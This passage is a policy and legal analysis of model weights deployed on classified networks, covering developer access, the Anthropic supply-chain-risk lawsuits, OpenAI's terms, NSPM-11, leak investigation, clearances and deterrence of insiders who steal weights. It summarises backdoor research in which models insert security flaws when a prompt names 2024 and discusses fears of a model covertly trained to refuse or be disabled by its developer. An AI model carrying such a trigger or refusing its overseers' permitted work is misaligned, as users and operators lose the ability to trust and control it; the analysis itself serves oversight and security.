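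The caps in the table are illustrative because the hosting agreements aren't public. Commercial technology contracts often limit liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits, sometimes with a higher limit for breaches of confidentiality. The $200 million figure is the ceiling the Pentagon set in 2025 for each of its AI agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A large cloud company could pay billions, so a developer with enough bargaining power should ask for a separate, much higher liability cap for the loss of its weights. The host would probably charge more or demand more control over access, and the extra control might be worth more than the promise to pay. An agency has less room to negotiate because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so they generally can't promise to cover an unlimited loss.

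## How much access does the developer lose if the weights are classified?

If an agency fine-tunes a model and classifies the result, the developer can't hold a copy, open the file or retrain it unless it has cleared staff and the agency gives them access. But a developer can lose most of its access even if the weights aren't classified. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off its own models on the Pentagon's networks because of the networks' isolation and the terms of its contracts. There is no public sign that anyone had classified those models' weights.

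The table separates these causes. It assumes that no official has classified the base weights themselves.

| Part of access | Legal status of the weights | Isolation of the network | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a copy | No loss of base weights. Holding fine-tuned weights takes a cleared site and the agency's consent | No effect on the developer's own copy | May entitle the developer to a fine-tuned copy |
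| Inspecting the deployed model | Only cleared staff with a need-to-know may open fine-tuned weights | Staff have to work inside the network | May allow or forbid visits |
| Updating it | Only cleared staff may retrain fine-tuned weights | New versions go in by drive or controlled link | Sets who approves a new version |
| Seeing logs | No effect, though the logs may be classified themselves | No live feed to the developer | May provide for reviewed summaries |
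| Investigating a suspected leak | Uncleared staff may not examine a leaked fine-tuned file | The evidence is on machines the developer can't search | May require the host to report a leak |
| Getting the weights back or proving deletion | The agency can't return fine-tuned weights to uncleared staff | Used drives usually stay inside or go for destruction | May require deletion and a certificate |

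### The copy the developer keeps

The developer delivers a model by copying its weights and keeps the original in its own data centre. The original doesn't change if the agency fine-tunes its copy, merges an adapter into it, marks the result Top Secret or has it stolen. The developer can still sell the commercial model and study the base weights for faults, because any fault in the delivered base weights is also in the original.

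A valid decision to classify the base weights would cover every copy, including the developer's, but such a decision is unlikely for a commercial model. A version built to order for an agency is more likely to be classified, and its developer might then have to restrict access to its own files.

The developer often never has a copy of fine-tuned weights, because agency staff or contractors make them inside the network. If the weights are Secret because someone could extract the training reports from them, the developer's engineers need the same permission to open them as anyone who wants to read those reports. Owning the weights doesn't remove this requirement, since a contract can give a company title to a file that its staff may not open.

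The developer loses less access if the fine-tuning is kept in a separate adapter. If the fine-tuned model misbehaves, a cleared engineer can switch the adapter off and run the same prompt on the base weights. If the fault persists, the developer can probably reproduce it on its own systems with an unclassified prompt. If it disappears, the adapter is involved, and only people with access to the adapter can investigate further. Once the adapter has been merged into the base weights, the host needs an unmodified copy of those weights to run this test.

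### What Anthropic could see after delivery

The best public evidence on access comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk. It had to file two because Defense Secretary Hegseth had relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts. Anthropic defended itself partly by explaining how little it could do to a model after handing it over.

Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in its April *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its staff couldn't log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model. Cleared Anthropic engineers could work with a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access and supervised them. In practice, the company could influence a model only before deployment.

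Judge Rita Lin, who heard the other case in California, treated most of this as undisputed. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, the versions of Claude made for national security customers. Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it supplied them to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave them, and the tool couldn't block anything. The limits on use were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

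Anthropic also couldn't patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so it had to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then tested the replacement with prompts that imitated real work, and compared its behaviour with baselines and human answers before approving it. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these tests, but it did respond to feedback.

The contracts are probably why Anthropic couldn't get the risk scores. The network's isolation explains why the company had no live connection to the model, but an official could still have reviewed a monthly summary and released it. A lack of clearance wasn't the reason either, because the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin's account of the facts also doesn't mention any decision to classify Claude's weights.

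In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission. On a classified network, Anthropic would have learned of the refusals only if someone had told it.

### The government's answer and the September ruling

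Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. In a later declaration, he argued that the company could affect its models before and after delivery.

By August the government had largely dropped the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. It now argued that Anthropic could secretly train a model before delivery to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments, and that testing might not catch this. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that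 the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them as it would hardware.

Anthropic's research supports the technical half of this argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. But any developer could train such a model, so the government still needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

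Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. This is a strong reply to an accusation of sabotage, but a weaker one to the fear that a company might train its next model to refuse work it has publicly opposed, such as fully autonomous warfare.

The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

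Part of the difference lies in the statutes. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may subvert a system, while the 2018 statute in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington majority also decided that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deliberate, deceptive subversion in mind. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

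Under the ruling, a developer can still be excluded even if it gives up access after delivery. The majority was concerned with the model's design, which any developer controls because it trains the weights. The government could remove this influence only by training its own models or testing developers' models much more thoroughly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department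 of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

### OpenAI's terms and the June memorandum

OpenAI published an outline of its own agreement for classified networks on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but the arrangement it described would leave it with more access than Anthropic had. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI operates the safety software around them and can update its classifiers, which are smaller programs that check prompts and answers. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are involved.

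If the terms work as described, a developer can keep some access to an isolated network by having cleared staff work inside it, and the difference between the two companies would be mainly contractual. However, the outline is OpenAI's own summary of its contract, and it doesn't specify whether OpenAI's staff see full prompts, summaries, or only whether the classifiers are running. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Lin's order, though he was not a neutral observer. The terms also don't describe the installation at Los Alamos, where OpenAI handed over the weights on drives.

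OpenAI's terms also have to comply with NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, under which no company may be able to block or disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The rule covers what a company is able to do, so a promise never to use a kill switch wouldn't be enough. It is somewhat unclear from the wording whether government approval could allow a company to keep the ability to disable a system, or only the ability to modify it.

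OpenAI's updatable classifiers are hard to reconcile with this, because a classifier that can block a prompt can prevent use. The company could probably comply by submitting each update for approval and letting the Pentagon override a block, but it would then have much less independent power to enforce its limits than the February outline suggests. Agencies are also to terminate the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits, including work they do as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

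None of this prevents an agency from giving a developer information, though the memorandum doesn't require agencies to share anything. The memorandum restricts companies' power over a system, and a developer gains no such power by reading a summary of the logs or hearing about a missing drive.

It could also spread the weights more widely. The White House gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models that can be reached from several separate secure networks. If the exchanges include a developer's base weights, more administrators will be able to copy them, and the developer may not know where all the copies are. A licence could limit the number of copies and require the agency to keep a list of where they are stored.

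### Investigating a leak and proving deletion

Google caught Linwei Ding because it could examine its own network's records. A developer whose weights leak from a classified network has to rely on the host's records and the host's willingness to disclose the leak. A cleared contractor that suspects it has lost classified information must report to the government, and the Espionage Act's duty to report lost defence material only requires telling a superior. Neither rule requires anyone to tell the developer. If a thief took only unclassified base weights, the security officer might reasonably conclude that no classified information was lost and close the inquiry.

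Asking questions can also be risky. Michael complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. A developer that wants to ask a host about suspicious copying would do better to rely on a written right to ask than on goodwill.

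Even without access to the network, the developer can make leaks easier to trace. Before delivery, it can give each host a slightly different copy of the weights, with changes too small to affect the answers, and record which host received which. If a copy appears online, the differences identify the host it came from. Rounding or further training could erase these marks, but a thief in a hurry may not do either. The developer should tell the government about the marks, because the Pentagon said it feared undisclosed alterations to a model.

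Classification makes the investigation harder if the leaked file is a fine-tuned model. Under the White House's 2009 order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify anything. The developer's cleared employees would therefore break security rules if they downloaded the file onto an office computer to check whether it was genuine, even if thousands of people had already downloaded it. They would need the government to examine the file or provide a suitable computer.

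The developer kept its own copy of the base weights, so it needs assurance that the agency has deleted the other copies more than it needs them back. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Removing a product from service may still leave its files in backups, and the published court papers don't mention any certificate of deletion.

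The Pentagon's standard agreement for contractors who receive another company's restricted data, at least before the February 2026 overhaul, required them to destroy every copy within 30 days of the agreement's end date and notify the owner. A developer could ask an agency for the same promise, but a signed certificate of destruction wouldn't prove that the copies were gone. Encryption offers better evidence, because destroying a key held in tamper-resistant hardware makes every stored copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. It doesn't affect a copy that an insider decrypted and took home earlier.

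Merged fine-tuned weights are the most awkward case when a licence ends. The file contains most of what the developer sold, but it also contains the agency's own work and is classified Secret, and the developer can't inspect it. Unless the contract covers this, the agency has an incentive to keep the file.

### What it takes to get access to classified weights

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company is eligible to do classified work. Under the federal rules for cleared contractors, a company can get one only if an agency or an already cleared company sponsors it for a real contract. Its senior manager and main security officers need personal clearances at the same level. To store classified weights in its own building, the company also needs approved storage and computers authorised for classified data. Without these, its cleared staff have to work at somebody else's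 site.

Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, which is long enough for a leading model to become out of date. A developer that starts that process only after an agency has fine-tuned its model will therefore be too late to help with that version.

Cleared engineers still have to show a need-to-know for the particular model. An agency that trained the model on reports from a compartmented programme may admit two of the developer's engineers and refuse the rest.

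Foreign ownership can delay or prevent a facility clearance. Officials ask whether a foreign investor could influence management in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work. A minority investor with no board seat usually calls for a modest safeguard, such as a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters. A foreign owner with real control may have to hand its voting rights to approved American citizens. This matters to AI companies because they raise a lot of money abroad. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

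The limits on foreign staff are stricter. Only US citizens can hold a personal security clearance. In rare cases the government grants a foreign national limited access for a specific contract, if the person has unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. This access goes no higher than Secret and excludes nuclear weapons data and most intelligence. Permanent residents count as foreign nationals under these rules, however long they have worked in the US.

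These limits would exclude a large part of a typical frontier laboratory. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from abroad have since become citizens, so the figures don't show how many could get a clearance. But the person who designed a model's training method may well be unable to examine the version the Navy fine-tuned.

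The laboratory then has to split its work between a small cleared team, which examines the classified model, and everyone else, who works on the base weights. If describing a failure to uncleared colleagues would reveal a secret, the cleared team has to construct an unclassified example of the same fault. This may work for a general problem, such as a model that invents sources. It works badly for a fault that appears only with classified data, which the cleared team might have to solve without the laboratory's best specialists.

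During the litigation, the government also raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals as a security concern. Anthropic replied that many leading AI companies employ them. That is a fair objection to being singled out, but a foreign government could still pressure an employee's family. The concern also applies to base weights. These are normally unclassified, so clearance rules don't restrict which foreign employees handle them in the developer's own data centres, although export controls might.

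### The case for keeping the developer out

Security is the best argument for excluding the developer. Each employee of the developer with access to a classified host is another person who could steal the weights or the logs. A permanent connection for updates would be worse, because someone who broke into the developer's systems could use it to send the military an altered model. Requiring each new version to go through a controlled transfer and a round of tests closes that route but adds some delay.

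The military also has good reason not to depend on a supplier's consent during an operation. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety. The evidence suggests that Anthropic could not have done this to a deployed model. A commander would still want tests and contract terms to confirm that before relying on the model to help choose targets.

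One argument against excluding the developer is that it makes the model harder to maintain. By watching how people use their models, developers find faults, including new ways to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. If one of these tricks appears on the public service, the developer can add a filter within hours, but the classified copy has the same weakness until the host installs its own filter or approves a new model. Slow approvals also make it harder for agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, as NSPM-11 directs.

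Exclusion also keeps the developer from learning about thefts. A developer that isn't told a copy is missing can't search for the file online, warn its customers or ask a court to order a seizure. A foreign laboratory could use the weights for a year before the developer noticed a suspiciously similar product.

The arguments for excluding the developer are convincing as reasons to deny it control of the running system, but much weaker as reasons to withhold information. An agency can refuse the developer any connection to the network and still send it reviewed fault reports, a count of the copies and prompt notice of a suspected theft. Some of that information will be too sensitive to release, particularly if it reveals a covert programme. The agency could then brief a few of the developer's cleared employees, who could start looking for the stolen weights without telling their colleagues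 where the leak came from.

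## Do heavier penalties deter host insiders?

Longer sentences would probably do little to stop host insiders from leaking weights. Most research on crime finds that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, though nobody has tested this on leaks of model weights. For a valuable commercial model, the federal sentencing guidelines recommend far more prison time for stealing a trade secret than for leaking Secret defence information under the Espionage Act, although judges often impose much less than the guidelines recommend.

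### One leak, sentenced twice

Federal judges start with a points system when deciding a sentence. Each offence has a base level, and facts about the crime and the defendant add or subtract levels. A table converts the final level and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months. Judges have to calculate this range but don't have to follow it, though they can't exceed the statutory maximum for each count.

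Suppose a cleared administrator with no criminal record copies a merged model, fine-tuned on Secret reports, and sells it to a private company abroad. No foreign government is involved, and the developer loses more than $750 million. The base levels below come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025). The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the top threshold in the loss table from $550 million to $750 million to allow for inflation, effective 1 November 2026 unless Congress objected.

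| Step | Defence information, carried out on a drive | Defence information, uploaded | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base level | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Loss above $750 million | – | – | +30 |
| Secret sent abroad | – | – | +2 |
| Abuse of a position of trust | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| No criminal record | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Level after a trial** | **24** | **30** | **38** |
| Range in months | 51–63 | 97–121 | 235–293 |
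| Range under a ten-year cap | 51–63 | 97–120 | 120 |
| **Level after an early guilty plea (−3)** | **21** | **27** | **35** |
| Range in months | 37–46 | 70–87 | 168–210 |
| Range under a ten-year cap | 37–46 | 70–87 | 120 |

In fiscal year 2025, 72% of people with no criminal history points received the reduction for a clean record, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Zero-Point Individuals*. A judge could refuse it to someone who caused a victim substantial financial hardship, but under the trade secret column the cap would make the result the same either way.

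The two columns for defence information differ because the guidelines treat documents and objects more leniently than "intangible information" that the leaker had reason to believe could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An insider who carries a drive out of the building is slightly easier to convict than one who uploads the file, yet the guidelines recommend a much shorter sentence for taking the drive. A judge might well see no sense in that distinction when the files are identical. Courts have had to choose between the two starting points before. *United States v. Aquino* notes that either can apply to section 793(e), and in *United States v. Malki* the presentence report started at level 30 for documents below Top Secret.

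Both offences carry a maximum of ten years per count. If prosecutors win two counts, then under the guidelines the judge should run the terms one after the other until the total reaches the recommended range, so the trade secret version could bring close to 20 years.

The trade secret version can be the more serious one even if the loss is far below $750 million. With the same adjustments, a loss above $2 million gives the same level as the drive, and a loss above $35 million gives the same level as the upload. The U.S. Sentencing Commission lets judges estimate the loss from the cost of developing the secret or from the fall in its value. A buyer who keeps the weights private may not reduce their value much, so the developer and prosecutors would prefer to use the development cost. The defence would reply that the developer still has its model and that the guidelines count only financial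 harm.

A statutory maximum is a poor guide to the sentence the guidelines recommend. Export control violations, for example, carry up to 20 years, but the guideline for evading national security controls starts at level 26, which gives 63 to 78 months after the same adjustments for trust and a clean record.

On paper, section 793 of the Espionage Act carries a lighter penalty for this leak than trade secret law does. Section 794, which covers leaks to foreign governments, carries a much heavier penalty than either. Its offense level starts at 37, which would give this administrator 210 to 262 months. For Top Secret information it starts at 42, which would give 30 years to life.

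### What judges have imposed

Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman in Massachusetts, is the convicted leaker whose job was most like a host insider's, because he maintained other people's classified workstations. According to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he ran hundreds of searches for intelligence unrelated to that job. From January 2022 he typed out or photographed what he found and posted it on Discord, a chat platform, to impress friends there. His superiors twice warned him to stop looking into classified intelligence, but he carried on, and the FBI did not arrest him until April 2023. He pleaded guilty to six counts, each carrying up to ten years, and was sentenced to 15 years. He still faced military charges (GBH, 2024), and a court-martial later added a dishonourable discharge.

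Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two Top Secret documents about an ally's military plans on 17 October 2024 and passed on photographs of them. The documents were on social media by the next day. The Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to over three years in prison* reports that a grand jury indicted him three weeks later and the FBI arrested him on 12 November as he arrived at work. He had been leaking other documents for months.

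Rahman pleaded guilty and cooperated. The Intercept's *Feds Seek “Unprecedented” Sentence Boost for CIA Leaker* (2025) reports that both sides agreed on a guideline range of about five to six and a half years, which fits the method above for Top Secret documents and a guilty plea (level 26, or 63 to 78 months). Prosecutors then asked for nine years, arguing that the sentence should deter future leakers. The judge gave Rahman 37 months and a $50,000 fine, citing his quick cooperation, previously law-abiding life and past trauma, according to The Intercept's *Trump Appointee Wanted to Lock Up CIA Leaker for a Decade* (2025).

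Sentences below the guidelines are common in leak cases. The table adds three people who gave secrets to journalists. Reality Winner was a National Security Agency contractor, Henry Frese was a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, and Jeffrey Sterling was a former CIA officer. Their guideline figures come from the Justice Department's *Government’s Sentencing Memorandum* (2018), *Government’s Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2020) and 2015 sentencing brief.

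| Leaker | Guideline figure, in months | Sentence, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 87–108 | 63 |
| Rahman | About 63–78 | 37 |
| Frese | 120 | 30 |
| Sterling | 235–293, by the government's calculation | 42 |

Trade secret sentences vary just as much. Linwei Ding received just under a year, Chenguang Gong 46 months and Peter Williams 87 months. Prosecutors wanted 108 months for Williams, and the range for offense level 29 is 87 to 108 months, so the judge probably stayed within the guidelines. In espionage cases, Harold Martin received nine years for hoarding files and Joshua Schulte 40 years, though his sentence also covered child abuse images.

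The Sentencing Commission's annual averages don't help much with this comparison. They combine leaks of defence information with export-control and other national defence offences. They also combine trade secret theft with fraud and other kinds of theft, so that average mostly reflects cases that didn't involve trade secrets.

The individual cases are also a poor sample because they include only people whom investigators identified and prosecutors chose to charge. In Winner's case, the Justice Department explained that a trial would have required it to declassify the report she had leaked, and that a bad ruling on classified evidence could end such a prosecution. The government therefore has a reason to accept short sentences, and sometimes not to prosecute at all. Companies have their own reasons to dismiss a thief quietly. Much of the evidence about harm is sealed, and Rahman's judge called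 the public part "small" compared with what was still classified. The only safe conclusion is that an insider who looked up these cases couldn't predict the sentence from the statute.

### Certainty and severity in research on crime

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, reviewed decades of studies in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer adds little. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) that crime responds to the number of police and to job prospects, but they found weaker evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

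Places with harsh sentences differ from other places in many ways, which makes the effect of the sentences hard to isolate. Good studies look for a sudden change in punishment that affects otherwise similar people. David Lee and Justin McCrary used the 18th birthday in Florida, when the courts begin to treat offenders as adults and expected prison time rises sharply. If severity mattered much, offending should have dropped substantially that week, but it fell by only about 2%.

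The best-known evidence that heavier penalties deter crime comes from California, where a third serious conviction could mean 25 years to life. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two qualifying convictions with people who had been tried for two such offences but convicted of only one. Those facing the third strike had 17–20% fewer felony arrests. Heavier penalties can therefore deter, but this reduction required the threat of decades in prison.

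Increases in the risk of being caught have sometimes had larger effects. After a 1994 terrorist attack in Buenos Aires, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car theft on the guarded blocks fell by about 75% relative to unguarded ones, with no visible effect a couple of blocks away. A closer parallel to an administrator whose actions are logged is Denmark's expansion of its DNA database, which made it easier to link people to any later crime. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021) found that being added to the database reduced reoffending over the next year by up to 42%.

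These results come mostly from street crime, and host insiders are older, employed and vetted. Research on tax evasion covers people more like them. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority to audit thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers. People hid almost none of the income their employers had already reported, but a substantial share of the income only they knew about. They would probably have faced similar penalties for hiding either kind, so the severity of the penalty doesn't easily explain the difference.

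Even certain punishment doesn't always deter people. In a randomised trial in Hawaii, people on probation who faced a short but immediate jail stay for every violation failed far fewer drug tests and were arrested less often. When researchers tried the approach on about 1,500 people in four other states, it didn't reduce rearrests overall. Many of those people had addictions, which presumably made it hard for them to respond to the threat of jail. An insider calm enough to plan a theft may be easier to deter, but that is a guess.

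### What the Defense Department learned about Americans who spied

The Defense Department's personnel security research centre has kept a database of American spies since the 1980s, based mainly on press reports and court records. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig analysed 173 people who had spied, or tried to, since 1947. Money was a leading motive during the Cold War. After 1990, divided loyalties became more common, 80% of the spies received no payment, and about two-thirds had volunteered rather than been recruited.

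Investigators caught some spies before they had passed on anything, often because the supposed foreign agent they contacted worked for the FBI, while others spied for many years. Aldrich Ames of the CIA spied for Moscow for nine years and was sentenced to life. Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency spied for Cuba for about 16 years and was sentenced to 25 years. Sentences in the database range from none, for people who died, fled or received immunity, to life.

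Long prison sentences didn't prevent these crimes, but this is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because a database of spies omits people who considered spying and decided against it. It also omits undetected spies, so the true average time to detection is longer than the recorded average.

How an insider leaks weights probably affects detection as much as the insider's motive does. The FBI searched Winner's home 25 days after she printed the report, and arrested Rahman 26 days after he printed the documents on Israel's plans. The government learned of both leaks quickly, because the news outlet contacted it about Winner's report before publishing and Rahman's documents appeared on social media. Williams, by contrast, sold hacking tools to a private buyer for three years. If an administrator posted weights on a public website, an investigation would start within hours, but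 selling them to a discreet laboratory might leave no sign outside the host's logs.

### A simple calculation

Economists often describe the deterrent effect of a penalty as

expected penalty = chance of punishment × weight of the punishment

If insiders weigh a punishment only by its years in prison, doubling the sentence deters them as much as doubling the chance of punishment. Starting from a 25% chance of five years, either change raises the expected sentence to two and a half years. This equivalence no longer holds once the calculation includes two realistic features.

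People tend to care less about distant years than about near ones. Suppose each further year in prison weighs 20% less with the insider than the year before. Five years then have a weight of

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36

and ten years a weight of 4.46. Conviction also ends the insider's career whatever the sentence, and this might weigh as much as another three years.

| Policy | Chance of punishment | Weight | Expected penalty |
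|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: five-year sentence | 25% | 3.36 + 3 = 6.36 | 1.59 |
| Double the sentence | 25% | 4.46 + 3 = 7.46 | 1.87 |
| Double the chance of punishment | 50% | 6.36 | 3.18 |

Doubling the sentence increases the expected penalty by about 17%, and doubling the chance of punishment increases it by 100%. The numbers are invented, but doubling the chance has the larger effect whenever people discount the later years of a sentence or lose something important on the day they are caught.

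The chance of punishment is itself a product of several chances. If the host has an 80% chance of noticing the copying, a 70% chance of identifying who did it and a 60% chance of seeing that person convicted, the overall chance is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 34%

If five administrators share one account, the chance of identifying the right person might fall to 30%, and the overall chance of punishment to 14%. Giving each administrator a separate login would more than double the expected penalty without any change in the law. The legal uncertainty about base weights also lowers the expected penalty, because it makes conviction less likely.

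Career damage should be counted separately from criminal penalties because an agency can impose it without a trial. It can suspend a clearance as soon as it has doubts about someone, and courts rarely second-guess the decision. An administrator without a clearance can't work on a classified network for any employer. If the next job pays $40,000 a year less, the loss over 20 years is $800,000, before legal fees. A civil servant or career soldier convicted under section 793 can also lose a federal pension. Trade secret theft isn't among the offences that trigger pension loss, so the Espionage Act may still be the harsher law for someone close to retirement.

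The calculation uses the actual chances, while insiders act on what they believe the chances to be. It also omits what they hope to gain. It treats every leak as equally harmful no matter when investigators catch the leaker, but one copy of the weights is enough to cause most of the damage, so the prospect of arrest a month later helps only if it stops the insider from leaking in the first place. Some insiders don't calculate in this way at all.

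### Four insiders

An administrator who sells weights for money comes closest to weighing a price against a risk, and is likely to stop if the risk looks high. Williams seems to have thought he was safe, with some reason, since his company put him in charge of looking for the thief. Adding five years to the maximum sentence would do little to deter someone who expects never to be caught. His case suggests that hosts should have someone outside the administrators' team review the team's logs. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would also help, because the seller would have to find an accomplice.

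Ideological insiders are harder to deter by either route. Rahman told the judge he had thought his leaks would protect Americans. Winner messaged her sister on her first day of work to mock the security officer's warning about insider threats, and she leaked the report three months later. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed National Security Agency surveillance in 2013, chose to identify himself. A better log won't deter someone who expects and accepts punishment. Insiders who want to change a policy without wrecking their own lives might reconsider, and a credible way to complain, such as to an inspector general, may influence them more than a threat. For those who still want to publish, the host has to rely on making the weights physically hard to remove.

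Most careless insiders never decide to commit a crime, so the threat of prison can at most make them more careful. The sentencing guidelines also recommend fairly short prison terms for gross negligence. Losing Secret information starts at level 13, which means 4 to 10 months with a clean record and a guilty plea, before any addition for abuse of trust. Accidentally losing only the base weights is probably not a crime, because trade secret theft requires intent. Harsher penalties might even backfire. A technician who notices that a backup drive is missing has more reason to keep quiet if reporting it could mean prison, even though staying silent about lost defence information is itself an offence. A host would do better to encrypt every drive by default and treat prompt reports leniently, since someone might still find the drive in the first few hours.

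Insiders recruited by a foreign state face by far the heaviest penalties, but only if the US can still arrest them. Monica Witt, a former Air Force counterintelligence specialist, went to Iran in 2013. US prosecutors charged her with espionage in 2019 and have not been able to try her. Someone who expects to escape to a country that will protect them may be deterred less by a life sentence with a very small chance of arrest than by a few years in prison with a large one. Detecting a theft quickly therefore matters more than being certain to detect it eventually. An alert is useful if it reaches the security office while two terabytes are still copying, but even a perfect reconstruction of events six weeks later comes too late. Hosts can also require staff to report foreign travel and suspend their access to the weights when they give notice. They should be careful about treating foreign relatives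 as a warning sign. Herbig found such ties more often among recent spies, but almost everyone who has them is loyal, and a rule that excluded them all would deprive the government of many good engineers.

Foreign recruiters can also pressure people who don't want to leave. An administrator in debt, or with family in the recruiting country, may fear the recruiter more than a US court. Unlike a longer prison sentence, a confidential way to ask for help gives this person another option.

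### Would an insider know that unmarked base weights are protected?

A penalty can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. Gary Kleck and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 residents of large American urban counties and found essentially no relationship between their beliefs about punishment and the actual figures for their counties. If Congress doubled the sentence for trade secret theft, most system administrators would probably never hear about it.

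Staff on classified networks know more about secrecy law than most people, but what they learn could mislead them about base weights. Their training teaches them to look for a classification marking, and properly labelled base weights would be marked "unclassified" or left unmarked. The nondisclosure agreement they sign covers classified information. An administrator could conclude in good faith that copying an unmarked commercial file breaks only an office rule, much like taking home a copy of Microsoft Word. Few would think of the Economic Espionage Act, and even fewer would think of export licences.

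The host could correct this by displaying a short notice whenever anyone opens the folder, such as "Unclassified. Trade secret of the developer. Do not copy off this system. Unauthorised copying or export may be a federal crime." The annual security briefing could explain the same point in two minutes, with Williams's sentence as an example, and both measures would cost almost nothing.

The notice would also make prosecution easier. To convict someone of trade secret theft, prosecutors generally have to show that the person knew the information was proprietary. A signed briefing record would help prove both this and the knowledge of illegality that export charges usually require. It would also be evidence that the developer took reasonable measures to protect its secret.

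Marking the base weights Secret to strengthen the warning would be a mistake. Unless an authorized official has validly classified them, the label is wrong, and it could make the developer's own staff unsure whether they may open their copy. People who see Secret markings on harmless files also learn to take them less seriously.

Notice has limits as a deterrent. Nearly all the documents Teixeira photographed carried classification markings, and he had received training and two personal warnings, but for over a year he faced no serious consequence for ignoring them. A briefing is therefore likely to work better if it also tells staff, truthfully, that the system records every copy under the name of the person who made it and that someone outside their team reads the records. In the Danish tax study, letters warning people of a likely audit led them to report more income before any auditor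 had looked at their returns.
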